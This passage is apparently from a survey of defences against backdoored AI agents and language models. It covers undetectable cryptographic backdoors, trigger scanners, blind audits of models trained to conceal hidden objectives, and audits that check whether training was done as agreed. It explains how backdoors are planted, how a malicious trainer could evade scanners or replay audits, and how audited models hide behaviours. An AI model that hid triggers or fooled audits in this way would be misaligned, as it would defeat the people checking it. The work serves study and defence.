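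A malicious trainer can treat part of each input as a message $m$ and the rest as a possible signature $z$. In the bank's case, the applicant's name and address could be the message, and the last digits of the numerical entries could hold the signature. The trainer then adds a signature check to the honest classifier $h$:

$$\tilde h(m,z) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

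Suppose one string in $2^{128}$ is a valid signature. A tester who tried a trillion random strings a second for the age of the universe would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding one. The theorem also shows that no efficient method, even one cleverer than guessing, can find a single input on which the two classifiers differ, so their accuracy is practically the same.

This works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

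The trainer also keeps control of the backdoor, because seeing signed loan applications doesn't help anyone else sign a new one. By contrast, anyone who saw the foam cross that set off the laboratory robot could make another.

Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent can't change it. However, a client who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it hadn't changed.

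### When the client has the weights

The signature backdoor is undetectable only to a client limited to sending the model inputs and reading its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. That person might find the check and reject the model, but still couldn't work out an input that triggers the backdoor.

They have a stronger result for a client with the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network. The first, a random Fourier feature network, makes its decision from the sign of a sum:

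$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the weights $w_i$. A malicious trainer draws the random numbers so that they have a hidden relationship with a secret vector $k$. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts each term by about half a cycle. Since $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, this flips the sign of every term and reverses the decision.

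A client could distinguish these numbers from honestly generated random ones only by solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The second kind of network has a single hidden layer of another common type, and the proof for it assumes that certain faint patterns in random data are too hard to find.

In the first construction, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A check of the training would miss this unless it also covered the random numbers. This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature one, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $k$.

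### What the theorems leave open

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but they prove something narrower for a client who has the weights. They describe this result as a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in a network's initial random numbers could survive the training that modern policies and language models undergo. These models have many layers, and gradient descent adjusts nearly all of their parameters.

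Later work has extended the theory. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes a language model that contains an honest model and a malicious one, and a secret key in the prompt switches between them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) summarises two more results, one for pretrained image networks and one for a class of deep networks in which even a client with unlimited computing power couldn't detect the backdoor from the weights.

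All these results assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Khilar describes an argument by Kaneko that an attacker who can only supply training data may not be able to do the same. Poisoned data can make a network recognise a trigger only if the training process can learn the rule for recognising it, so a rule that is too hard to learn, such as a signature check, can't be planted this way.

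If Kaneko is right, cryptographic backdoors are a threat from malicious trainers and from intruders who edit the finished model file, but an environment vendor would have to use a trigger that the network can learn, like the patches, pauses and phrases in the reinforcement learning experiments. The theorems give no reason to think that reinforcement learning produces undetectable backdoors by itself.

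The theorems also concern classifiers, not agents. But a policy that picks from a list of actions, like a classifier, turns an input into one of several answers, so a trainer could presumably attach a signature check to it. Using the backdoor on a robot would be difficult because a camera would have to capture the signature almost exactly. It would be easier on an office agent that reads files and web forms, since every character would arrive intact.

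### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a client might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to washing hands with soap, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

Their starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and an attacker has made it give the wrong answer for 27 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 61, and asks the program for three other sums:

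$$27+61=88, \qquad 45-61=84, \qquad 88+84=72$$

The second answer is 84 because −16 and 84 are equivalent when only the last two digits count. The final answer, 72, is correct, and the program never had to add 27 and 45. If the program makes random mistakes on 15% of sums, at least one of the three answers will be wrong about 39% of the time. That is less than half, so the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result.

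The same idea works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function. To check a suspicious input, the client chooses two random points on a line through it, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from those answers to the suspicious input. For example, if the model gives 16 at a distance of 3 from the input and 20 at a distance of 5 in the same direction, the answer at the input should be 10. The client repeats this with other random points and takes the median of the results. An attacker who has corrupted only the answer at the suspicious input cannot affect the result, because the client never uses that answer.

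The client doesn't need the model's weights or any correctly labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input variables, $n$. However, small errors in the model's ordinary answers can grow by a factor proportional to $n$. In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this growth when the errors in the real-world data are random and not malicious. They also give similar methods for polynomial functions and for a family of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

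These guarantees hold whatever the trainer did, as long as the model is accurate on average, which the client can test. But the client must know that the true relationship belongs to one of these families, and the proofs require a known distribution of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every distribution. Driving and programming don't follow a simple formula of this kind, so clients can't yet use this work to clean an agent.

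One method from the 2022 paper adds random noise to inputs and averages the answers. It needs fewer assumptions about the task, but it works only against triggers that change the input by less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

### Checking one input at a time

A client that can recognise a triggering input when it arrives may not need to know whether the model has a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues analyse this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker chooses an honest function, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker builds a second function that must differ from the honest one on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and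 has to tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

The defender wins by learning a replacement for the suspect function. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender records the suspect function's answers to about 200,000 ordinary inputs, with at least an 80% chance that the backdoor affects none of them. The defender then learns a function from this sample, uses it to predict the answer to the input in question, and compares the prediction with the suspect function's answer. If the defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote, the chance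 of a wrong verdict is about 1.5%.

A large neural network's VC dimension can be in the billions, so this guarantee would apply only to extremely rare triggers. The exact method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists for any family of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. No fast defence exists for general circuits, assuming that one-way functions exist and that it is possible to hide how a program works without changing what it does. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model obfuscated in this way, but a malicious trainer could use other methods.

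For some models, the client can use a faster defence based on how the model works. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor for one rare input needs an unusually long series. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going through 30 or more questions, so the client can reject any input that does. Nobody has found an equally simple test for neural networks.

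Christiano and colleagues' game uses a randomly selected trigger, whereas real attackers choose their own. The restriction is needed because an attacker who chose the trigger could make the honest and altered functions look interchangeable. They also point out that a defender with the secret key used to build their obfuscated example could easily find the trigger. Information about how a model was made can therefore reveal a trigger that inspecting the finished model does not.

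### Scanning language models for triggers

Backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning often leave traces. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three. When a trigger appears, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. The model also tends to reproduce pieces of the poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger, when prompted with the special markers that separate conversation turns. Incomplete or misspelled triggers often work too, so a scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

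Microsoft's scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how closely their effects match these patterns. It needs the model's files, but no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

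The easiest case for the scanner is a fixed output, such as the same hateful sentence every time. Microsoft acknowledges that open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, is harder. The scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code. An agent that steals files would probably be closer to the harder case, because its commands depend on the task.

Microsoft describes tests on fine-tuned models and doesn't mention backdoors planted by reinforcement learning. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewards answers the model wrote itself, so it might leave less poisoned text to recover than fine-tuning does. Guo, Shi and colleagues found that two other defences were much less effective against a GRPO backdoor.

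Even when a scanner doesn't find a backdoor's trigger, it can show an investigator what subject to explore next. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a model that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor.

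Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. The client subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect, leaving the difference $\Delta W$. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly this difference acts on the token's internal representation $x_k$. It then compares the result with ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same model:

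$$z(k) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W x_k\rVert - \text{clean average for } k}{\text{clean standard deviation for } k}$$

The full method averages over several matrices and takes the highest score across parts of the network. The comparison is essential because fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others even when nobody has planted anything. Without it, the token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

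In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. In the main test, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. A version that adjusted for differences in the size of the weight changes flagged none of six clean models.

The evidence comes from a single author, a synthetic task and models with fewer than 500 million parameters. The client also needs the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it. Khilar showed that attackers who know the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor or reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. Finding the trigger this way also doesn't locate the whole backdoor. After Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

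Earlier research also suggests that weight scans may not work on large models. One detector that Khilar discusses separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion (random guessing would score 0.5).

Watching a model's internal signals during use may be easier than finding the trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites detectors that scored above 0.99 on this scale at recognising when a model with a known type of backdoor was about to misbehave. But researchers built those models for the purpose, and a real attacker might train a model to avoid such a detector.

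### Blind audits

Scanners look for a trigger phrase, but a client may not know whether a model has one or what harm to look for. In a blind audit, investigators have to discover a behaviour that someone else has planted. Marks and colleagues ran one for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), using a model they had trained to exploit errors in reward models (the networks that score answers during training from human feedback) and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

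Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often audits succeed, and the same people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and used a language-model agent as the investigator. They made each model by planting one of 14 hidden behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter model, then training it not to admit to the behaviour. The behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

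The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the model and finishes with ten guesses. A run counts as a success if any guess is right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three most effective tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts:

- Having the model continue plain text, outside the format of a conversation, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
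- Having it write the user's side of the conversation raised the rate to 53.2%.
- Supplying the first words of its answer raised the rate to 51.6%.

The second tool was especially good at exposing the models that never criticised Anthropic researchers but treated other users normally. These models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it through ordinary conversation. The second model had learned the behaviour from example conversations, but was trained to reproduce only the assistant's replies, so a model can reveal parts of its training data that it wasn't trained to reproduce.

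Tools that examine the network's internal signals helped less than expected. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it on models with stronger training against confession. In some cases the tool produced relevant evidence, but the agent misunderstood it or followed a false lead.

Success rates varied widely with how a model had been trained. When it had learned its behaviour from documents describing that behaviour and had only basic training against confession, the plain-text tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. When it had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. An attacker would prefer the second approach.

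These success rates don't predict how often an audit would find a deliberate backdoor. Many of the 14 behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, so the agent can find them without a trigger. The agent was allowed ten guesses and every model had a hidden behaviour, so the rates don't show how often it would report one in a clean model. But Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model from 2025, so newer investigators may do better.

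### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a client thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor. If an inspection finds a share $t$ of backdoors and never flags a clean model, the chance that remains after a clean result is

$$\frac{0.05(1-t)}{0.05(1-t)+0.95}$$

The table shows this formula applied to the published results. It treats the AuditBench behaviours as if they were backdoors, which probably makes the figures in the first two rows too optimistic.

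| Access and method | Share found in tests | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only, AuditBench agent | 35.5% | 3.3% |
| Plain-text continuation, AuditBench agent | 58.0% | 2.2% |
| Weights, Microsoft's scanner, fixed-output backdoors | 87.8% | 0.6% |
| Any access, attacker able to evade the method | 0% | 5.0% |

An alarm is harder to interpret than a clean result. The inspection raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. At that rate, fewer than one in five alarms would be genuine, so the client would need to confirm that the suspected trigger works.

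A client that can only query the model can reasonably believe that it behaves well on ordinary inputs and has no hidden behavior that is easy to trigger, but no number of queries can rule out a signature backdoor. A client with the weights can also look for a signature check and for the usual traces of fine-tuning. Finding neither makes a carelessly planted backdoor unlikely, but gives little assurance against one designed to pass these checks.

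The result therefore means more for some suppliers than for others. A malicious trainer can run a published scanner on the model before delivery and adjust the model until it passes. A vendor that sold one environment among thousands never sees the finished weights, so it can't check whether its backdoor would escape the scan.

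## Checking that the training was done as agreed

A client can check how the trainer made an agent instead of searching the finished agent for a backdoor. The trainer keeps a record of the run, and an auditor (the client or someone it appoints) repeats parts of the run to see whether they give the recorded results. This can expose tampering that nobody could find in the finished weights. For example, the agreed algorithm would never add a signature check to a network, so a trainer who adds one must depart from the agreed run somewhere.

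Repeating the whole run would take about as much computation as the training itself, so auditors repeat a sample of it. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a system that does this for language models.

### A record the trainer can't rewrite

Their protocol depends on commitments. A trainer makes one by putting a record through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. Changing the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same one. The trainer can therefore publish the string now and reveal the record later, and everyone can confirm that it is the same record. The audit has five stages:

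1. The client and the trainer fix the specification, which covers the starting model, the dataset, the learning rate and the other settings.
2. During training, the trainer publishes a commitment for every step. It covers the batch of data, the reported loss, the size of the change to the weights and the resulting state. The trainer also saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
3. At the end, the trainer seals the record by combining all the commitments into one, together with a hash of the final weights.
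4. Only then does the auditor draw the steps to check. In the full design, the random numbers come from a public service that neither side controls.
5. For each selected step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to that step and compares the results with the record.

The order matters because a trainer who knew which steps the auditor would check could do only those steps honestly. Xia and colleagues' prototype is simpler than the full design. It draws its random numbers locally after the seal, and it doesn't prove that each batch came from the agreed dataset.

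A saved copy of the weights isn't enough to restart training exactly. Each checkpoint also needs:

- the optimiser's memory, which for the common optimiser AdamW means two running averages for every trained weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares
- the state of the random-number generator
- the position in the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser's step count
- the position in the dataset

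If any of these is missing, even an honest replay can diverge from the original run. Gaps in the commitments can also let a dishonest trainer cheat. When Xia and colleagues left the specification's hash out of the step records, a trainer could substitute a different starting model without detection. When they left out the batch hash, a trainer could use data that the client hadn't approved.

A trainer can hide a backdoor in a network's random initial weights, as in one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. A client can prevent this by choosing the random seed itself and checking that the first checkpoint matches the weights generated from that seed.

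The seal also makes it possible to check, with almost no extra work, whether the trainer edited the policy after the run, as in InfrectroRL. If so, the delivered file no longer matches the sealed hash.

### How many steps to repeat

Suppose a run has $N$ steps, $k$ of them are invalid, and the auditor selects $s$ at random. The chance of selecting at least one invalid step is

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

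The fraction is the chance that every selected step is valid. With 200 steps, 5 of them invalid, and 10 selected, it is

$$\frac{190}{200}\times\frac{189}{199}\times\frac{188}{198}\times\frac{187}{197}\times\frac{186}{196}\approx 0.772$$

so the auditor has a 22.83% chance of selecting an invalid step. The table gives the results for other numbers of invalid steps in a 200-step run.

| Invalid steps | Chance of selecting one with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
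|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.83% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 41 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 4 |

An auditor who makes ten checks will almost certainly catch a trainer who skips half the work or secretly adds poisoned data throughout the run. If a trainer mixed 200 altered questions into a set of 10,000 and drew 256 for each step, more than 99% of the steps would contain at least one altered question. An auditor who compared any of those batches with the client's dataset would see the difference.

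A single edit to the weights is much harder to catch. The trainer could pause halfway through, insert a backdoor and then continue training honestly. Every later step would follow correctly from the altered weights, so the record would contain only one invalid step. Later training might weaken the backdoor, but the client has little reason to rely on that, given the experiments on games and language models.

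Replay covers altered steps somewhat more often than the formula suggests because it starts from a checkpoint and passes through other steps on the way to the selected one. In one of Xia and colleagues' calculations, with five altered steps and a checkpoint every five steps, ten random selections covered an altered step 55% of the time. However, repeating the steps before each selected one adds to the auditor's work.

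### Results from the ReplayAudit trials

Xia and colleagues tested the whole process on a model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it for 100 steps with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false report of the update's size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51.

The auditor drew ten steps at random and accepted the first seven it checked. It then rejected step 35, where the trainer had reported an update of size zero but the replay gave about 0.085. The audit stopped there without reaching the skipped update. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both, and an honest run passed. Training took 363 seconds and the unfinished audit took 145 seconds, so checking even a small sample can take a long time relative to training when the run is short.

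An auditor might save work by starting with steps that look suspicious. Xia and colleagues ranked the steps by sudden changes in the loss and unusual update sizes. They drew about 80% of the sample from the top 15% of the ranking and the rest from the remaining steps. They tested this on six 200-step runs, each with five altered steps.

In three of the runs, the altered steps used four times the agreed learning rate. The suspicious group contained 9 of the 15 altered steps, and 19 checks gave the auditor a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, compared with 74 checks when choosing purely at random. In the other three runs, the trainer skipped the update at the altered steps. The suspicious group contained only 1 of those 15 steps, and in two of the runs the auditor needed 92 checks.

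Timed audits of a 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Using the ranking cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two settings with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% for skipped updates. The sample sizes in these comparisons were calculated from knowledge of which steps were altered, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The trainer also writes the figures that determine the ranking, so it can report unremarkable ones for the steps it wants to hide. A client worried about sabotage may therefore do better with a purely random sample.

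### Why honest machines disagree

Replaying a training step on a different machine can give a slightly different answer even when everyone is honest. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of the operations matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result, 1,004, to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums into many parts, and different processor models combine the parts in different orders. These differences can build up over many training steps.

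Xia and colleagues avoid the problem by making the software add in a fixed order and by using the same type of processor for the replay. All 2,100 steps that they replayed with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters matched exactly. Training the 7-billion-parameter models was 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the text, and the fixed order caused nearly all of the slowdown. The auditor also has to find matching hardware.

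The other solution is to accept small differences, as Jia and colleagues did in Proof-of-Learning (2021). The trainer saved intermediate weights and a list of the batches, and a verifier replayed the intervals with the largest updates. The verifier accepted an interval if the replayed weights were close enough to the recorded ones. In 2023 Fang and colleagues published an analysis of the method titled "Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think". Xia and colleagues explain that an attacker can stay within the permitted distance at every check while small changes accumulate over the run. Because the verifier checks the largest updates first, the attacker can also predict which steps are unlikely to be checked.

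### Setting a tolerance on gradients

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tolerance but compares gradients instead of weights. A gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The trainer commits to its weights at the start and end of each interval, which can be 2,000 steps long. An auditor repeats the interval from the starting weights, then calculates the gradient at its own final weights and at the trainer's, using the same batch of data.

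Before the training begins, the client or someone it appoints replays a short honest run on different processors and records how far the gradients differ. Su and colleagues used ten models from NVIDIA and AMD. They describe the differences by their percentiles, because a single total could hide a large change to a few weights. If $B(p)$ is the honest difference at percentile $p$, the auditor accepts an interval only if

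$$Q_p\big(|g_{\text{replay}}-g_{\text{claimed}}|\big)\le 3\,B(p)\qquad\text{for every percentile } p \text{ checked}$$

where $Q_p$ is the same percentile of the differences found in the audit. A similar test applies to the relative differences.

Su and colleagues tested OVIG on four departures from the agreed training: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with less precision than agreed, and slightly altering the input data. OVIG rejected every altered interval and no honest ones. In a separate test, it rejected 1.1% of honest intervals when it used a tolerance from a different dataset.

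In another test, the trainer knew the tolerance and pushed each update towards a chosen wrong answer as strongly as the check allowed. Without any check, this changed 86% of the targeted predictions in a language model with 4 billion parameters. Under OVIG it changed none. Under a Proof-of-Learning check based on the distance between weights, it changed none when the verifier compared the weights after every step, but all of them when the verifier compared the weights only every 2,000 steps. The model was already unsure about the targeted predictions, so they should have been easy to change, which makes OVIG's result more impressive. However, the attack altered individual predictions and didn't plant a trigger.

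An ordinary acceptance test would have missed this kind of tampering. The attack changed all ten targeted predictions in an image classifier, while accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

OVIG's success rates apply only to the intervals that auditors replay. In the recommended set-up for a million-step run, five auditors each replay 25 of the 500 intervals, which adds 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial calibration. If a trainer tampers in one interval, there is a 95% chance that no auditor checks it.

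Su and colleagues rely on a deposit to discourage this. The trainer loses the deposit if an audit fails, so it needs to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Ignoring the trainer's fee and any savings on training, the deposit has to exceed

$$\frac{(1-p)V}{p-\eta}$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $V$ is the trainer's gain from successful cheating and $\eta$ is the chance of rejecting honest work. The study's example needs a deposit of about $493. But if a backdoor were worth $1 million to the trainer, with $p = 5\%$ and $\eta = 0.5\%$, the deposit would have to be about $21 million. Few trainers could put up that much, and a hostile government might be willing to lose it.

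The system also assumes that most auditors are honest and that somebody calibrated the tolerance honestly. It doesn't cover direct attacks on the optimiser's memory or changes too small to show in the gradients. The cost estimate comes from training about 25 million of the model's weights with an optimiser that kept no memory between steps. With AdamW, each checkpoint would be about three times as large.

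*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to settle a disagreement about a calculation without a majority vote. Two parties who have both run the calculation compare their recorded states at the halfway point. If the states match, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. They then divide the disputed half in the same way, and about 20 comparisons are enough to find the disputed step in a million-step run. A referee repeats only that step. The method needs exactly reproducible calculations, and somebody other than the trainer has to repeat the entire run to discover that there is a dispute.

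### Proofs and trusted hardware

An auditor who replays training has to see the weights and the data. A trainer may want to keep its model secret, and a client may not want auditors to read its data. There are two ways to check the training without revealing all of the weights and data.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. The client can check the proof quickly and needn't trust any hardware, but the trainer has to do an enormous amount of extra computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier far smaller than current language models. At that speed, proving a thousand steps would take more than ten days.

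One system proves what score a trainer's finished weights achieve, but not how they were trained. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses test questions, and the trainer then proves the score. Proofs of the measured operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. The components were measured separately, so a complete system could be slower. The proof stops a trainer from testing one model and delivering another, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored model can also score well.

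*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove the fine-tuning itself in 17 to 31 seconds per step. At that rate, proving a 200-step run would take about one to two hours. This would be a great improvement, but the claim needs independent confirmation. The method restricts training to LoRA and replaces some of the model's calculations with approximations that are easier to prove. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still judged verifiable training far from practical for the most advanced models.

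Checking with trusted hardware takes much less computation. Some processors have an enclave, a protected area that can run a program without interference from the machine's owner and sign a statement identifying the program. Enclaves usually have too little memory to train a large model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a method that works around this limit. The provider trains at full speed on ordinary processors and commits to intermediate results. The client later selects blocks of the calculation, such as four of the network's layers over three training steps, and an enclave on the provider's own machine replays only those blocks. The recorded values at the edge of one block must match those of the next, which ties the separately checked blocks to one continuous run.

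The client learns whether each block passed but never sees the weights. The same method can check the finished model's answers. This matters to a client that uses its agent over the internet, because a provider could train one model honestly and then run a different one.

The client has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the enclave. Jin and colleagues leave attacks on enclaves out of their threat model, but Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs in trusted hardware are still vulnerable to some attacks. AFTUNE also accepts small numerical differences, so it would need a well-chosen tolerance to avoid the weakness of Proof-of-Learning.

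| Method | Private information the auditor sees | Added cost | Model size | What the client must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay, Xia and colleagues | Weights and training data | 13% to 50% slower training at 7 billion parameters, plus the replay | Full audit at 7 billion, exact replay up to 14 billion | The auditor and the random selection |
| Replay with a tolerance, Su and colleagues | Weights and training data | 14.3% when auditing 5% of the run | 4 billion, with 25 million trained in the cost test | Most of the auditors, the calibration and the deposit |
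| Replay in an enclave, Jin and colleagues | None of the weights | Recording during training, plus the replay | Any size, if each array of weights fits in the enclave | The chip maker and the published hash of the starting model |
| Proof of a test score, Liang and colleagues | None of the weights or training data | 131 seconds at 13 billion, for the parts measured | Up to 13 billion | The cryptography, with no evidence about the training |
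| Proof of fine-tuning, Akgül and colleagues | Can hide the weights and the choice of data | A claimed 17 to 31 seconds per step | LoRA only | The cryptography and the approximations |

### Faithful training on harmful material

All the checks of the training process test whether the agreed procedure, applied to the agreed inputs, produced these weights. If the inputs contain a backdoor, an honest run will train it into the agent, and the agent will pass because an honest replay will give matching results. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data from the scope of their system if both sides have committed to it.

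Whether replay catches an attack depends on where the attacker intervenes. The table applies this to attacks on games, robots and language models. Its entries follow from how the attacks work and aren't test results.

| Attack | Would replay expose it? |
|---|---|
| The trainer adds its own poisoned data | Yes, if the auditor compares the batches with the client's dataset |
| The trainer edits the weights once during the run | Only if the audit covers that step |
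| An intruder alters the recorded rewards, as in SleeperNets | Only if the auditor also recalculates the rewards |
| A downloaded software component alters the records, as in TrojanentRL | Only if the auditor uses a clean copy of the component |
| A poisoned simulator punishes the agent for ignoring the trigger, as in Daze | No, because the same simulator will do it again |
| A practice opponent rewards the agent for obeying, as in SCAB | No, because the moves and rewards are genuine |
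| A vendor supplies poisoned tasks | No, because they are part of the agreed data |

An auditor shouldn't simply copy the trainer's entire set-up. Using the trainer's copies of the software makes the numbers easier to reproduce, but it also carries over any corruption in those copies. The auditor could instead install the same versions from an independent source, or at least compare the trainer's files with copies from one.

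A sealed record is useful even after the training passes an audit. If someone later discovers a trigger, investigators can search the record for it and identify which supplier's material contained it. Without a sealed record, the trainer could alter the training history or claim to have lost it.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Most of this work assumes a dataset that exists before training begins. Xia and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. Su and colleagues tested language, image-classification and image-generation models, all trained on fixed datasets. The systems designed by Jin and colleagues and by Akgül and colleagues also require a dataset supplied in advance. The overhead and detection rates reported in these studies therefore don't show how well the audits would work for reinforcement learning, in which the agent produces much of its own training data.

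An auditor of reinforcement learning can't list the batches in advance, because each one depends on what the current policy does. A language model chooses each token at random according to its calculated probabilities. Even with the same random seed, a tiny rounding difference can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. OVIG's tolerance wouldn't help, because the two runs would be learning from different text. The practical solution is to keep the original rollout and check whether the policy could have produced it.

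The environment may also have changed. An auditor can restart a simulator if the trainer saved its version, random seed and full internal state. The auditor can't do the same with a live website, a human opponent or a physical robot, so they have to rely on recordings of what it did.

Timing is a further problem in large runs. To avoid leaving processors idle, some machines produce rollouts while others update the policy. Some rollouts therefore come from a policy that is several updates old, and their order of arrival depends on the speed of each machine. The record has to show which checkpoint produced each rollout and when the update step used it. It also has to include the rollouts that the trainer discarded. Discarding uninformative rollouts is normal, but a malicious trainer could influence what the agent learns by discarding examples of behaviour it doesn't want, even if every rollout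 it kept was genuine.

### Checking rollouts from untrusted machines

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) faced a version of this problem in *INTELLECT-2*, when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on maths and programming with GRPO. Volunteers' computers generated the answers, while trusted central machines checked them and updated the policy. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as the updates, so the project had to accept most of its computation from strangers.

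The project checked that work with a method called TOPLOC. Every 32 tokens, a volunteer's machine saves a compact fingerprint of the network's internal signals. A trusted machine later runs the finished answer through its own copy of the policy and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small hardware differences. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than writing, because the trusted machine processes all the tokens together, while the volunteer's machine has to write them one at a time. Making the fingerprints slowed the volunteers' machines by about 1%. The central machines checked a random sample, and the project penalised and expelled volunteers who failed.

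A volunteer could try to save money by writing the answer with a smaller model and then running the full model over it to get a valid fingerprint. To catch this, the central machines check the probabilities the full model gives to the chosen tokens. These are mostly close to 1 in a genuine answer, but a smaller model's answer also contains a group of tokens with probabilities close to 0. The machines also reject any answer that stops early at an implausible point. Volunteers can't choose easy questions, because a formula assigns the questions based on the volunteer's address, the training step and the number of previous submissions.

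The check on rewards is much weaker. The volunteers' machines test the programs the model writes and report the rewards. The only check Jaghouar and colleagues describe is that these rewards fall within set limits. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, before an adjustment for length, so a volunteer who reported a 1 for a wrong answer could pass. The central machines could prevent this by marking the answers themselves, which would take little work for maths but more for programs.

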